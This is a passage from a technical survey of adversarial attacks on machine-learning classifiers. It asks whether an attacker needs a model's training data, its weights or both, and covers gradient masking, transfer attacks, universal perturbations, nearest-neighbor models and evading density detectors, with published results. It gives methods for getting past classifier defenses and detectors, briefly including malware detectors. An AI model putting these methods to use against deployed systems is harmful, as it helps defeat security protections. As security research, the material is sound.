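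Ge and colleagues add that if a defense works better against translucent-box attackers than against white-box ones, the difference must come from randomness in training. This is right if the translucent-box attacker has the exact training data, because r is then the only input to the training function that the attacker lacks. But their definition gives the attacker only the data distribution, and a surrogate trained on other samples would also differ from the target because of the data.

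Their experiments give a rough measure of how much harder an attack is when the attacker is unsure of the weights. Fooling a single CIFAR-10 model with known weights took an average change of 0.17, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. Fooling eight similarly trained models with one change, as a careful translucent-box attacker would do with surrogates, took 0.25. The eight-model attack needed a larger average change for every defense and dataset in the comparison. An example that fools all eight surrogates may still fail on the real target.

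### When transfer attacks do better

An attack that uses a model's weights sometimes does worse than one crafted on a surrogate, which should never happen if the weights contain everything relevant. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained a digit classifier to resist changes of up to 0.15 per pixel, then attacked it with changes of 0.4. The fast gradient sign method succeeded on 43.29% of images with the classifier's own gradients and on 71.25% with a surrogate's.

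The surrogate attack didn't use the training data, so knowledge of that data can't explain this result. The attacker starts with a small set of representative inputs, such as ten images of each digit, and uses the target to label them. The attacker then trains a surrogate on those labels, uses it to generate new inputs in the directions where its output changes most, and labels these with the target too. A white-box attacker could do all of this on their own computer, because they have the target's weights.

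Papernot and colleagues attribute the result to gradient masking, in which a defense leaves the model without useful gradients but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. The surrogate hasn't had the same defensive training, so its gradients still point towards inputs that fool both models. When they instead trained the classifier to resist changes of up to 0.3, the order reversed. Attacks with changes of 0.4 succeeded on 29.56% of images using the classifier's own gradients and 10.30% using the surrogate's.

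The spam classifier above shows how masking can happen. Multiplying its weights by 1,000 gives (2000, −1000, 500). This multiplies every score by 1,000 without changing its sign, so every input keeps its label. The original input now scores 700, and at such high confidence the gradient is the weights multiplied by roughly 10⁻³⁰⁴, which rounds to zero in the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use. The fast gradient sign method then leaves the input unchanged, although the right perturbation would still flip the label once ε exceeds 0.20. An attacker who notices the problem can fix it by dividing the weights by 1,000.

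Croce and Hein found the same problem in a published defense for CIFAR-10. The model classified 81.3% of unaltered images correctly, and an attack with the cross-entropy loss lowered this only to 79.7%, because nearly all the gradients had rounded to zero. When they attacked the same weights with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the model's scores, accuracy fell to 44.5%.

Masking can also arise unintentionally during training. Tramèr and colleagues studied Inception v3, an image classifier that other researchers had trained on adversarial examples from a single-step attack. The loss had become sharply curved around each image, so the gradient there was a poor guide to the loss a little further away. They therefore took a small step in a random direction before calculating the gradient. The table gives the model's error rates, all with the same perturbation budget.

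| Attack on the defended Inception v3 | Error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.0% |
| Single step, using the model's own gradient | 26.6% |
| Single step, transferred from one of four other models | 35.2% to 36.3% |
| The most successful of 20 transferred attacks | 40.8% |
| Two steps, using the model's own gradients | 58.3% |
| A random step, then a single step using the model's own gradient | 64.8% |

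In the last two rows, the attacker used only the target model and did much better than any of the transferred attacks. The random step requires no knowledge. These results rule out an explanation that the first four rows alone might suggest, which is that the other models contained information that the target's weights lacked.

Gradient masking was common among early defenses. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a single 2018 machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Their threat model gave the attacker the architecture, the weights and the defense, with no mention of the training data.

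Some defenses clean up an image before classifying it, using a step that has no usable gradient. An attacker can still run this step as normal to get the model's answer, then calculate the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged. Because that is nearly true, the resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to follow.

Athalye et al. and Carlini et al. both treat a black-box attack that beats a white-box one as a warning that the white-box attack needs improvement. Better attacks have often changed the results. Croce and Hein combined three gradient-based attacks with one that uses only the model's outputs, and ran them with fixed settings on 49 published models. None of the four attacks uses the training data. For 48 of the models, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 percentage points.

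The training data can still help testers find such problems. Carlini and colleagues recommend also trying a transfer attack from a surrogate that is as similar as possible to the defended model and trained on the same data. If the transfer attack succeeds where the direct attack fails, the testers know that their direct attack is too weak, and they already have working adversarial examples that the training data helped them find.

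## When does training data help an attacker who already has the weights?

Training data may still help an attacker who has the weights if they want a single change that works on many inputs, if the target stores its training examples and compares each input with them, or if the attacker needs to know which inputs would look normal to whoever checks them. In each situation, similar data may work as well as the exact training data, but definitions of white-box access differ only on whether to include the exact data.

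### One change for many inputs

A universal perturbation is a fixed change, v, that the attacker chooses before seeing the inputs it will alter. The aim is:

h(x + v) ≠ h(x) for most x drawn from μ

Here h is the trained model, μ is the data distribution, and no value in v may be larger than ε. The weights determine h but not μ, so the argument that the weights are enough doesn't apply here. The attacker also needs some idea of what inputs the model will receive.

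*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that uses a set of sample images to build v, a single perturbation that changes the model's labels for many images. The algorithm starts with v = 0 and takes the images one at a time. If adding v doesn't already change an image's label, the algorithm uses the weights to calculate the smallest extra change that would, adds it to v, and shrinks v if it exceeds the size limit. It goes through the set several times, until v changes enough of the labels. After that, the attacker only has to add v to each new image.

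"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" describes an attack that adds the same perturbation, v, to every image. For each of six networks, v was built from 10,000 training images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, and tested on 50,000 other images. It changed no pixel by more than 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. The fooling rate, which is the share of images whose label changes, ranged from 77.8% to 93.7% across the networks. It was at most two percentage points higher on the images used to build v, so the perturbations depended very little on which images were used.

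The number of images mattered more. With 500 images, one for every two categories, the fooling rate on GoogLeNet was just over 30%, compared with 78.9% with 10,000.

A different algorithm can work with far fewer images. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for the change that most disturbs the output of one of the network's early layers, averaged over a small batch of images. With 64 images they reached fooling rates of 44% to 60% on three networks, and with 16 they reached 56% on one of them. They estimate that the earlier algorithm needed about 3,000 images for similar results. They describe the 64 images as less than 0.15% of a dataset of 50,000, which suggests that they used test images and no training data.

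### Similar images and unrelated ones

Whether an attacker can use unrelated images instead of training data depends on the algorithm. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, ran Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' algorithm on 10,000 photographs of places instead of ImageNet images. The fooling rate on GoogLeNet was only 28.2%. With random noise instead of photographs, it was 10.6%, about the same as for a random perturbation.

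*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) describes an attack that works about as well with unrelated photographs as with training images. The attacker picks one label, such as "sea lion", and looks for a single perturbation that pushes every image towards it. When the researchers built the perturbation from ImageNet training images, GoogLeNet gave the chosen label to 59.9% of test images, averaged over eight labels. When they instead used each of three other collections, one of which contained only photographs of places, the average was between 58.9% and 60.0%.

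Their explanation is that v itself contains strong features of the chosen label, and the network treats the photograph underneath as background noise. The photographs used to build v only need to provide a varied background. Plain white images and random noise gave worse results.

The same researchers state that an attack without a chosen label has to use the original training data, but their formula seems to require only similar data. It lowers the model's score for each image's correct label, so each image needs a correct label among the model's categories. New photographs of the same kinds of object would have such labels too, and the attacker could also use the model's own answers as labels.

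### Universal perturbations without any images

Attackers can also build a universal perturbation from the weights alone. Mopuri and colleagues do this by choosing v to make the network's layers respond as strongly as possible. They minimize:

−log( ‖l₁(v)‖ × ‖l₂(v)‖ × … × ‖l_K(v)‖ )

where lᵢ(v) is the output of layer i when v is the only input, and ‖ ‖ measures its size. The extra activity disturbs each layer's picture of the image a little more than the last, until the network gives the wrong label.

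The attack had a higher fooling rate when the attacker had some information about the training data. In one version, the attacker knows the average and range of the pixel values and adds the perturbation v to random noise with those properties. In another, the attacker adds v to actual training images. Across six networks, the fooling rate averaged 58% with no data, 69% with the average and range, and 81% with training images.

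The gap has since narrowed. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, noticed that a network can assign different labels to different regions of a universal perturbation. One network labelled a whole perturbation "safe" (the kind with a lock), but labelled regions of it "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". Their attack therefore crops random regions from the unfinished perturbation, enlarges them, and uses them as sample images for the next step. The attacker in effect makes substitute data from the weights. In *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (2018), the attacker similarly generates "class impressions" from the model to stand in for real images.

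The table gives fooling rates for attackers who have the weights. All the perturbations have the same limit of 10 on the 255-point scale.

| Attack | Data used | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random perturbation | None | 10.3% | 8.6% | 9.0% |
| Mopuri and colleagues | None | 58.6% | 45.5% | 29.8% |
| Mopuri and colleagues | Average and range of pixels | 71.4% | 63.1% | 37.3% |
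| Mopuri and colleagues | Training images | 83.5% | 77.8% | 66.7% |
| Lee and colleagues | None | 81.4% | 96.3% | 85.7% |
| Strongest data-using attack in Lee and colleagues' comparison | Training images | 92.1% | 98.4% | 94.0% |

Real images still help by 2 to 11 percentage points on these three networks. But attacks without data improved by more than this gap between 2018 and 2025 on every network in the table, so much of the apparent need for data was due to weaker algorithms.

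The "data-free" attacks were also not entirely free of data. Mopuri and colleagues used 1,000 unrelated photographs to decide when to stop, and Lee and colleagues chose some of their settings by testing them on 1,000 ImageNet training images, although those settings made little difference in most of their tests.

A more serious limitation is that these methods were designed for convolutional networks, which process an image through small local filters. Against DeiT3, an image classifier with the transformer design now common in large models, Lee and colleagues' method had a fooling rate of only 9.5%, even with DeiT3's own weights. They believe universal attacks that use data have the same weakness, but they give no figures for such attacks on DeiT3, so it is unclear how much having images would help an attacker.

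### Models that store their training examples

Some models have no weights in the usual sense. A nearest-neighbor classifier stores its training examples and gives a new input the label of the closest one. A k-nearest-neighbor classifier uses the most common label among the k closest. In both, the stored examples determine the predictions, as weights do in a neural network.

Suppose a spam filter measures one feature and stores two messages, a spam message at 0 and an ordinary one at 4. The boundary is halfway between them, at 2. A spammer whose message is at 1 can get it past the filter by moving it to 2.1.

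If the spammer instead has two similar messages from another source, a spam message at −1 and an ordinary one at 4, they would put the boundary at 1.5. They might then move their message to 1.6, which the filter would still label as spam. They could make a larger change to allow for error, but they need the stored messages themselves to find the smallest change that works.

*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) includes the training data in its definition of white-box access. For nearest-neighbor classifiers, the definition almost has to include it, because an attacker without the stored training examples doesn't have the model.

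They test two white-box attacks. The direct attack finds the closest stored example with a different label and moves the input towards it. The other attack deals with the fact that a nearest-neighbor classifier has no useful gradient, since its answer stays the same until the input crosses a boundary and then changes all at once. The attacker replaces it with a smooth version in which every stored example votes, and closer examples count for more:

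score for a label = (sum of exp(−‖x − z‖²/c) over stored examples z with that label) ÷ (the same sum over all stored examples)

The constant c controls how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. This score has a gradient, so the attacker can apply the fast gradient sign method to it and then try the result on the real classifier. The direct attack did more damage.

Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who had other samples from the same distribution and could query the target. These attackers trained surrogates, some with the same smooth formula, and did less damage than the white-box attackers. This fits the spam example, but it doesn't isolate how much having the exact training data helps, because these attackers also didn't know the target's classifier type.

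Their paper also distinguishes the data a developer trains on from the data the model keeps. They propose a defense that deletes some training examples so that the remaining examples with different labels are far apart. The classifier then uses only the reduced set, and so does the direct attack. An attacker who has the reduced set gains nothing from the deleted examples, because they no longer affect any of the classifier's answers.

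Support vector machines have the same property. A support vector machine with two labels computes a score of this form:

score(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

Each xᵢ is a training example and yᵢ is its label, written as +1 or −1. K measures how similar two inputs are, and training sets the numbers αᵢ and b. Most of the αᵢ are usually zero, and the developers can discard those examples. The rest, called support vectors, stay in the model, so anyone who copies the model also gets that part of the training data. But if K is the dot product of the two inputs, the sum reduces to one list of weights, and the model doesn't need to store any examples.

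### Deep k-nearest neighbors

Papernot and McDaniel combined the two kinds of model in a defense called deep k-nearest neighbors. As *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) explains, the defense runs an input through a neural network and searches for neighbors at each layer, using the network's internal representation of the input instead of its pixels. An adversarial example may end up close to examples with the wrong label at the last layer, but this is harder to achieve at every layer.

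An attacker who has copied the network's weights but not the stored examples can fool the network, but can't calculate which neighbors the defense will find. If they also have the exact training data, they can run every example through the network, record each layer's output, and use those outputs to calculate the neighbors.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, point out that the deep k-nearest-neighbor defense was hard to test because no efficient attack existed for k-nearest-neighbor classifiers with many neighbors and high-dimensional data. Their new attack was moderately stronger than simple attacks on ordinary k-nearest neighbors, and much stronger than earlier attacks on the deep version. The defense had looked safer than it was partly because the earlier attacks were weak, the same problem that gradient masking causes in neural networks.

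The stored examples don't have to come from the network's training data. A related defense for ImageNet models searches for neighbors quickly enough to use a collection of more than a billion images. If such a collection came from somewhere else, the attacker would want access to it, and the training data couldn't replace it.

### Detectors built from training data

A developer can also leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that rejects unusual inputs. The detector's standard for what is usual normally comes from the training data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such defenses and defeated all of them.

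One of the ten, by Feinman and colleagues, estimates how densely the training data is packed around an input. If the classifier gives x the label t, the detector compares x with all the training examples that have that label:

KDE(x) = average over s in Xₜ of exp(−‖F(x) − F(s)‖² / σ²)

Xₜ is the set of those examples, F is the output of the network's last hidden layer, and σ sets how close counts as close. The score is high if x resembles many training examples and low if it resembles few. The detector rejects x if the score is below a threshold. (The formula in Carlini and Wagner's paper lacks the minus sign, without which the score would rise with distance.)

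To get past the detector with full knowledge of it, Carlini and Wagner added a term to the quantity that their attack minimizes:

max( −log KDE(x′) − m, 0 )

Here m is the median of −log KDE over the training set. The term is zero when the altered input x′ looks at least as normal as the median training example, and grows as x′ looks less normal. The attack first finds an adversarial example that fools the classifier, then adjusts it until the detector also accepts it.

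The attack worked on handwritten digits from MNIST, but it had to change the images more. The average straight-line distance between the original and altered images rose from 2.05 without the detector to 3.81 with it, enough for people to begin to notice. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, no special attack was necessary, because for 80% of the test images the adversarial example had a higher density score than the original photograph.

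The formula uses every training example with label t, but Carlini and Wagner's attack still worked when they used a random sample of 100 training images to save time. It worked equally well, with the same average distance, when they used only images that the defender hadn't trained on. In the two-message spam filter, by contrast, a slightly different example moved the boundary. The likely reason for the difference is that the density score is an average, which is about the same over a hundred examples as over thousands, while a nearest-neighbor classifier's answer can depend on a single example.

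Another detector in their study relies on principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the training images vary most and least. Adversarial digits differed from normal ones mainly in the directions of least variation. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the edges of the images, where MNIST pixels are almost always black. Typical attacks lighten these pixels slightly. An attacker could learn this from a handful of digits from any similar source and then leave the edges unchanged. This difference did not appear on CIFAR-10.

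An attacker had even less reason to want the training set when facing the statistical test by Grosse and colleagues, which compares a batch of inputs with normal data. Carlini and Wagner's ordinary attack wasn't designed to evade this test, but it got past it with batches of 100 digits and with a batch of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

### Which inputs are valid?

An adversarial example has to be a valid input that the model misclassifies. Validity is easy to check for images, because any grid of pixel values from 0 to 255 is an image. But a row in a table of bank customers might contain an age, an income, a marital status and a type of employment, and many combinations of these values could not belong to a real person. He et al. add that people can easily spot altered values in a table but overlook small changes to pixels.

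Besides checking whether an attack changes the model's answer, the benchmark therefore measures how far the altered row is from the original, how many values changed, and whether the row still fits the data's statistical distribution. An attacker can't work out that distribution from the weights with any confidence.

Of the six attacks that He and colleagues describe, only LowProFool, which Ballet and colleagues designed for tables, uses statistics of the data to choose its changes. It looks for the altered row x′ that minimizes:

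‖(x′ − x) ⊙ v‖²

while still changing the model's answer. In this formula v is a list of importance scores, one for each feature, and ⊙ multiplies each change by the score for its feature. The scores come from correlations in the data, and changes to important features cost more. The attack therefore prefers to alter features that a person checking the row would probably ignore. The attacker needs one number per feature, and could estimate these numbers fairly well from a few hundred similar customers.

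Training data can also reveal how the inputs were scaled. Developers usually convert each column to a standard scale before training by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose incomes in the training data have a standard deviation of $12,000, and the attacker calculates that raising the scaled income by 0.1 would get a loan approved. The income on the form then has to rise by $1,200. An attacker who estimates the standard deviation as $12,500 from other data would raise it by $1,250, only $50 more than necessary. The deployed system has to apply the same scaling to every new customer, so an attacker with a copy of the whole system already has the exact figures.

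The rules for valid combinations of feature values mostly come from outside the data. For example, an attacker doesn't need a bank's records to know that a 20-year-old can't have worked for 25 years. A bank's training set can show which unusual combinations occur, but data on another bank's customers would show much the same. If the bank's software automatically rejects certain combinations, those rules are part of the deployed system.

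Altered malware has to keep working, but an attacker can check this by running it, without the detector's training data. The data would be more useful for making malware resemble harmless software, for example in the text strings it contains. But harmless programs are easy to collect, and the attacker doesn't need the particular ones the detector learned from.

### Is the exact training set ever necessary?

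Training data can help an attacker who already has the weights when it saves them work, when it is part of the deployed system, or when it shows which inputs will pass as normal.

| Case | What the data does | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation | Saves calculating a new change for each input | Similar inputs, or for some networks no data |
| Nearest neighbors, support vector machines | Forms part of the deployed system | The stored examples |
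| Deep k-nearest neighbors | Forms part of the deployed system | The network and the stored examples or their representations |
| Density detector | Forms part of the deployed system | About 100 similar examples, on MNIST |
| Tabular data | Shows which rows look normal | Similar rows and common sense |
| Malware | Shows what harmless programs look like | Any harmless programs, and a way to run the altered file |

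The first row needs a qualification. An attacker who sees each input before it reaches the model can use the weights to attack it individually, so a universal perturbation only saves computing time. An attacker who has to choose the change in advance, perhaps by putting a sticker on a camera lens, can't do this and needs sample images to stand in for the unseen inputs. No amount of computing on a single image can replace those samples.

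In these cases, the attacker needs the exact training set only if the deployed system contains it. Training data affects a system's answers only through the weights or stored examples that training leaves in it. If the attacker doesn't know the inputs in advance, their distribution also matters, but the training set is only one sample from that distribution.

An exception in principle is an attacker who wants to fool the model on its own training examples. This attacker needs the examples because they are the inputs to alter, just as someone altering a photograph of a panda needs the photograph.

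The exact training data might also be the only data of its kind. For example, a hospital could train a classifier on scans of a disease so rare that no other collection exists. If data-free methods failed on that classifier, an attacker who wanted a universal perturbation for such scans would need sample images from the training set. Even then, the experiments with 16 and 64 images suggest that a small part of the set might be enough.

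## What can an attacker do with the training data but without the weights?

An attacker who has a model's training data but not its weights can train a surrogate model on the data, craft adversarial examples on the surrogate and use them on the target. These transfer attacks often work, but in most experiments they fool the target less often than attacks that use its weights, or they need larger changes to the input to succeed as often. The exact training set seems to produce a better surrogate than similar data, but attackers with only similar data have also succeeded.

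### How a transfer attack works

The developers made the target by running h ← train(H, X, Y, r). An attacker who has X and Y can make a surrogate in the same way:

h′ ← train′(H′, X, Y, r′)

The attack has four steps:

1. Choose an architecture H′ and a training algorithm train′, copying the target's if they are known.
2. Train the surrogate h′. The random choices r′ will differ from the developers' choices, so a neural network trained this way will have different weights from the target.
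3. Run a gradient attack such as PGD on h′. The attacker has all the surrogate's weights, so this is a white-box attack on the surrogate.
4. Give the altered input to the target.

*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, says that for an attack to succeed, the surrogate must resemble the target, at least in where it draws the boundaries between labels, and the attack must find examples that work on more than the surrogate. Some attackers cannot check either condition in advance. For example, someone writing malware may be unable to query the detector that protects the victim's computer.

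The spam classifier from the earlier worked example shows how a surrogate can mislead an attacker. The target has weights (2, −1, 0.5) and gives the input (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) a score of 0.7, which means "spam". Suppose the surrogate has weights (1.8, −1.2, −0.3). It also classifies the input as spam, with a score of 0.9 − 0.48 − 0.06 = 0.36, but its third weight has the wrong sign.

To lower the surrogate's score, the attacker subtracts ε from the first feature and adds ε to the second and third. Raising the third feature is a mistake, because it raises the target's score:

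2(0.5 − ε) − (0.4 + ε) + 0.5(0.2 + ε) = 0.7 − 2.5ε

The target's label flips only once ε exceeds 0.28. An attacker with the target's weights lowers the score by 3.5ε, so they need an ε of just over 0.20.

For any linear classifier with weights wᵢ, a perturbation crafted on a linear surrogate lowers the target's score by:

ε × (sum of all |wᵢ| − 2 × sum of |wᵢ| where the surrogate has the wrong sign)

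In the example this is ε × (3.5 − 2 × 0.5) = 2.5ε. The mistake has little effect because the third weight is small. If the surrogate had only the first sign wrong, the result would be ε × (3.5 − 4) = −0.5ε, and the attack would make the message look more like spam. A surrogate with inaccurate weights can therefore still be useful if it has the right signs for the features with the largest weights in the target. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks explains why adversarial examples carry over to models with other architectures and training sets.

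An attacker can correct wrong signs by training several surrogates and attacking them together. Suppose the attacker trains two more spam classifiers, with weights (2.1, −0.9, 0.6) and (1.9, −1.1, 0.4), and lowers the sum of the three scores. The summed weights are (5.8, −3.2, 0.7), which all have the right sign, so the attack is as good as one that uses the target's own weights.

Ge and colleagues tested this idea on image classifiers with nine training schemes, most of them defenses. They trained 16 models under each scheme, each on a random half of the training data, so a surrogate and its target had about half their examples in common. Adversarial examples crafted on eight surrogates at once fooled other models far more often than those crafted on one with the same perturbation size. The success rate rose again when the researchers kept only the examples that also fooled at least five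 of seven further surrogates. The attacker never queries the target but has to train 15 models.

The attacker also has to decide how large a change to make. The spam surrogate changes its answer once ε exceeds 0.11, but the target's score is still about 0.43 at that point, so an attacker who stops there will wrongly think the attack has worked. The usual remedy is to increase ε until the surrogate is confidently wrong. When the surrogate's score reaches −0.6, ε is 0.29, which is enough to fool the target.

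In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained two linear classifiers on the same handwritten digits from MNIST, penalizing large weights more heavily in one of them. They found the smallest changes that made each classifier wrong on every image. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the lightly penalized classifier needed an average change of 0.062 per pixel, and the other needed 0.1. The changes made for the lightly penalized classifier barely affected the heavily penalized one, which got 11.7% of the altered images wrong, compared with 10% of the originals. The larger changes, made for the heavily penalized classifier, caused the lightly penalized one to get 87.1% of the images wrong.

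For a linear classifier, the exact training data can be as useful to an attacker as the weights. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so anyone who has X, Y and the training settings can calculate it. The wrong sign in the spam example would have to come from training on different data or with different settings. A neural network has many good solutions, and random choices during training determine which one the developers get. The attacker can't recover those choices from the data.

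### Keeping the data and removing the weights

The simplest way to measure how much less effective an attack is without the weights is to train the same network twice on the same data, with different random starting weights, and use one copy to attack the other. Mądry and colleagues did this on the CIFAR-10 photographs with a standard network and a version with layers ten times as wide. They trained each both in the ordinary way and robustly, meaning on adversarial examples from PGD. The table gives the accuracy of each network under a seven-step PGD attack that could change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255.

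| Target network | Unaltered images | Attack with its own weights | Attack from a second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, ordinary training | 92.7% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| Wide, ordinary training | 95.2% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| Standard width, robust training | 79.4% | 47.1% | 57.7% |
| Wide, robust training | 87.3% | 50.0% | 64.2% |

For the ordinary networks, an attacker with the data, the architecture and the training method hardly needed the weights. An attack computed on the second copy of the wide network did more damage than one computed on the target's own weights, so the direct attack must have missed some adversarial examples.

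The weights mattered more for the robust networks. The direct attack lowered the wide network's accuracy by 37.3 percentage points, and the attack from a copy lowered it by 23.1. For the standard-width network, the drops were 32.3 and 21.7 points. Without the weights, the attacker caused about 62% of the direct attack's accuracy loss on the wide network and 67% on the standard-width one.

The difference was larger on MNIST, where Mądry and colleagues' robust network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly. Their strongest direct attack, with 100 steps from each of 20 starting points, reduced this to 89.3%. The same attack computed on a second copy of the network reduced it to 95.7%, a drop about a third as large.

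They looked for the cause by comparing gradients. When they trained two ordinary MNIST networks on the same data, the gradients for the same image pointed in somewhat similar directions. After adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method, the two networks' gradients were much less alike. In the spam example, this corresponds to a surrogate with more of the signs wrong. Attacks also transferred less well between larger networks.

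Tramèr and colleagues tested bigger models on ImageNet. They trained their surrogates on the target's own training images but generally used a different architecture, so these attackers generally lacked the target's architecture as well as its weights. The table gives error rates for Inception v3 and a related image classifier, Inception ResNet v2. They tested Inception ResNet v2 both with ordinary training and after adversarial training with a single-step attack.

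| Attack | Inception v3 | Inception ResNet v2 | Inception ResNet v2, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 19.6% | 19.8% |
| Best single step from another model | 43.8% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| Most successful of 20 transferred attacks | 51.2% | 44.4% | 34.5% |
| Single step, own weights | 69.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
| Two steps, own weights | 86.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

On the two undefended models, even a single step with the model's own weights caused more error than any transferred attack. A second step added 16 to 20 points of error on all three models. An attacker with a surrogate can also take more steps, but Tramèr and colleagues note that multi-step attacks transfer less reliably than single-step ones. Their random first step strengthened attacks that used the target's own weights but weakened transferred attacks. This is probably because a more precise attack depends on details of the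 surrogate that the target doesn't share.

Much of the later work on transfer attacks tries to prevent this kind of overfitting to the surrogate, and Suya and colleagues describe several approaches. Some attacks smooth the gradient by combining it with gradients from earlier steps or nearby pixels. Others transform the input in different ways while calculating the perturbation, much as developers vary their training images. A third group disturbs the surrogate's intermediate layers instead of its final answer, because different networks may learn similar features there.

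Suya and colleagues also question the usual way of comparing transfer attacks, which gives every attack the same number of steps even though a step takes much longer in some attacks than in others. A real attacker works offline on the surrogate and cares about the time available. When Suya and colleagues compared attacks by running time, some could take more steps and succeeded more often than in the usual comparison.

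### How robust training changes the attack

Robust training lowers the success rate of transfer attacks, and it can also make the training data almost useless to an attacker who doesn't know how the developers trained the target.

Mądry and colleagues attacked their robust wide network with adversarial examples made on a surrogate that had the same architecture and training data. When the surrogate was trained ordinarily, accuracy fell only from 87.3% to 86.0%. When it was trained robustly, accuracy fell to 64.2%. Against an ordinarily trained wide network, an ordinary surrogate reduced accuracy to zero, while a robust one left it at 79.7%. The attackers had the exact training data in all four cases, so the large differences came from whether they had also copied the training algorithm.

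Matching the algorithm matters less if the defense mainly masks gradients. The defended Inception v3 discussed earlier was about equally vulnerable to single-step attacks from defended and undefended surrogates. Even with an undefended surrogate, an attacker could find adversarial examples that attacks using the model's own gradient missed.

Tramèr and colleagues then designed ensemble adversarial training, a defense specifically against surrogates. In standard adversarial training, the adversarial examples come from the model in training, which can learn to produce weak examples. The ensemble method takes some of its examples from other models that are already trained, so the model in training can't affect how strong those examples are.

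On Inception ResNet v2, the error rate under the most successful transferred attack was 44.4% with no defense, 34.5% with the earlier defense and 27.0% with this one. The model with this defense had an error rate of 20.2% on unaltered images. In the opening round of a 2017 competition, it came first among 70 defenses, with an average accuracy of 95.3% against other entrants' attacks. Those attacks had little effect on average, since the model classified 97.9% of the unaltered competition images correctly.

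The same training gave little protection against an attacker with the weights. Two-step attacks and attacks with a random first step caused about as many errors as they had on the defended Inception v3, which misclassified more than half the images under those attacks. For a model defended this way, a leak of the weights would help an attacker far more than a leak of the training data.

Developers can also try to make training less predictable, so that two models trained on the same data differ more. Ge and colleagues proposed one such method, Random Spiking, which during training replaces the outputs of randomly chosen units near the start of the network with random noise.

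Fooling eight ordinary MNIST models at once took an average change of 2.50, 18% more than the 2.12 needed to fool one model with known weights. With Random Spiking, the averages were 2.77 and 2.06, an increase of 34%, which suggests that the method made the models less alike. On CIFAR-10, the increase was similar for ordinary models (47%) and models with Random Spiking (53%). There the method mainly made the models harder to attack in general, since fooling even one model with known weights took nearly twice as large a change as it did without Random Spiking.

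### Exact data and similar data

In all their experiments, Mądry et al. and Tramèr et al. trained the surrogate on the target's own training set. Researchers also have to vary the data to find out whether the attacker needs that particular set.

Szegedy and colleagues did this in one of the earliest experiments on adversarial examples. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks with different layer sizes on one half, and a third, with the same layer sizes as one of the first two, on the other half. They then altered test images just enough to fool one network every time, and gave the altered images to the other networks. They repeated the test after enlarging the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel. Each range in the table covers attacks in both directions.

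| Surrogate and target | Error rate, smallest changes | Error rate, enlarged changes |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, different layer sizes | 6% to 26% | 96% to 98% |
| Different training data, same layer sizes | 6% to 8% | 27% to 43% |
| Different training data, different layer sizes | 5% to 8% | 22% to 50% |
| Random noise of the same size | 2% to 3% | 3% |

When the changes to the images were enlarged, having the target's training data helped an attacker much more than having its layer sizes. An attacker with the exact data but the wrong layer sizes fooled the target nearly every time, while one with the right layer sizes but different images of the same kind succeeded less than half the time. Even so, the attacker with different images did at least ten times better than random noise in most cases.

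This is the clearest evidence that the exact training set can help, but it comes from three small networks of a kind that researchers rarely use for images now, each trained on only 30,000 images. Two small samples are more likely than two large ones to differ in ways that affect what a network learns, so the advantage of having the exact set may shrink as training sets grow, though the experiment doesn't test this.

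Carlini and Wagner showed that an attacker can make up for having different data by making larger changes to the inputs. Their "limited-knowledge" attacker knows how the developers trained a defense but has neither the trained defense nor the exact training data, so the attacker trains a surrogate on a separate dataset of similar size and quality. As a baseline, Carlini and Wagner tried this attack on an undefended model, using one half of MNIST to train the surrogate and the other half to train the target.

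Their attack can be set to overshoot. It lowers the following quantity, where t is the label the attacker wants and Z gives the surrogate's score for each label:

max( highest score of any other label − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

With κ = 0, the attack can stop once the surrogate gives the label t, but a larger κ makes it continue until the surrogate's score for t exceeds its score for every other label by at least κ.

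The attack using the surrogate and its half of the data fooled the target 98% of the time. The altered images were an average distance of 5.1 from the originals, compared with 2.05 for an attack using the target's own weights, so the attacker without the weights or the exact data had to change the images about two and a half times as much. Carlini and Wagner didn't test an attacker who had the exact data but not the weights, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from lacking the weights and how much from lacking the data.

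The gap was larger on CIFAR-10, where examples that transferred needed changes about four times as large as examples that didn't have to transfer. But the smaller changes to these photographs were so slight that people still couldn't see changes about four times as large.

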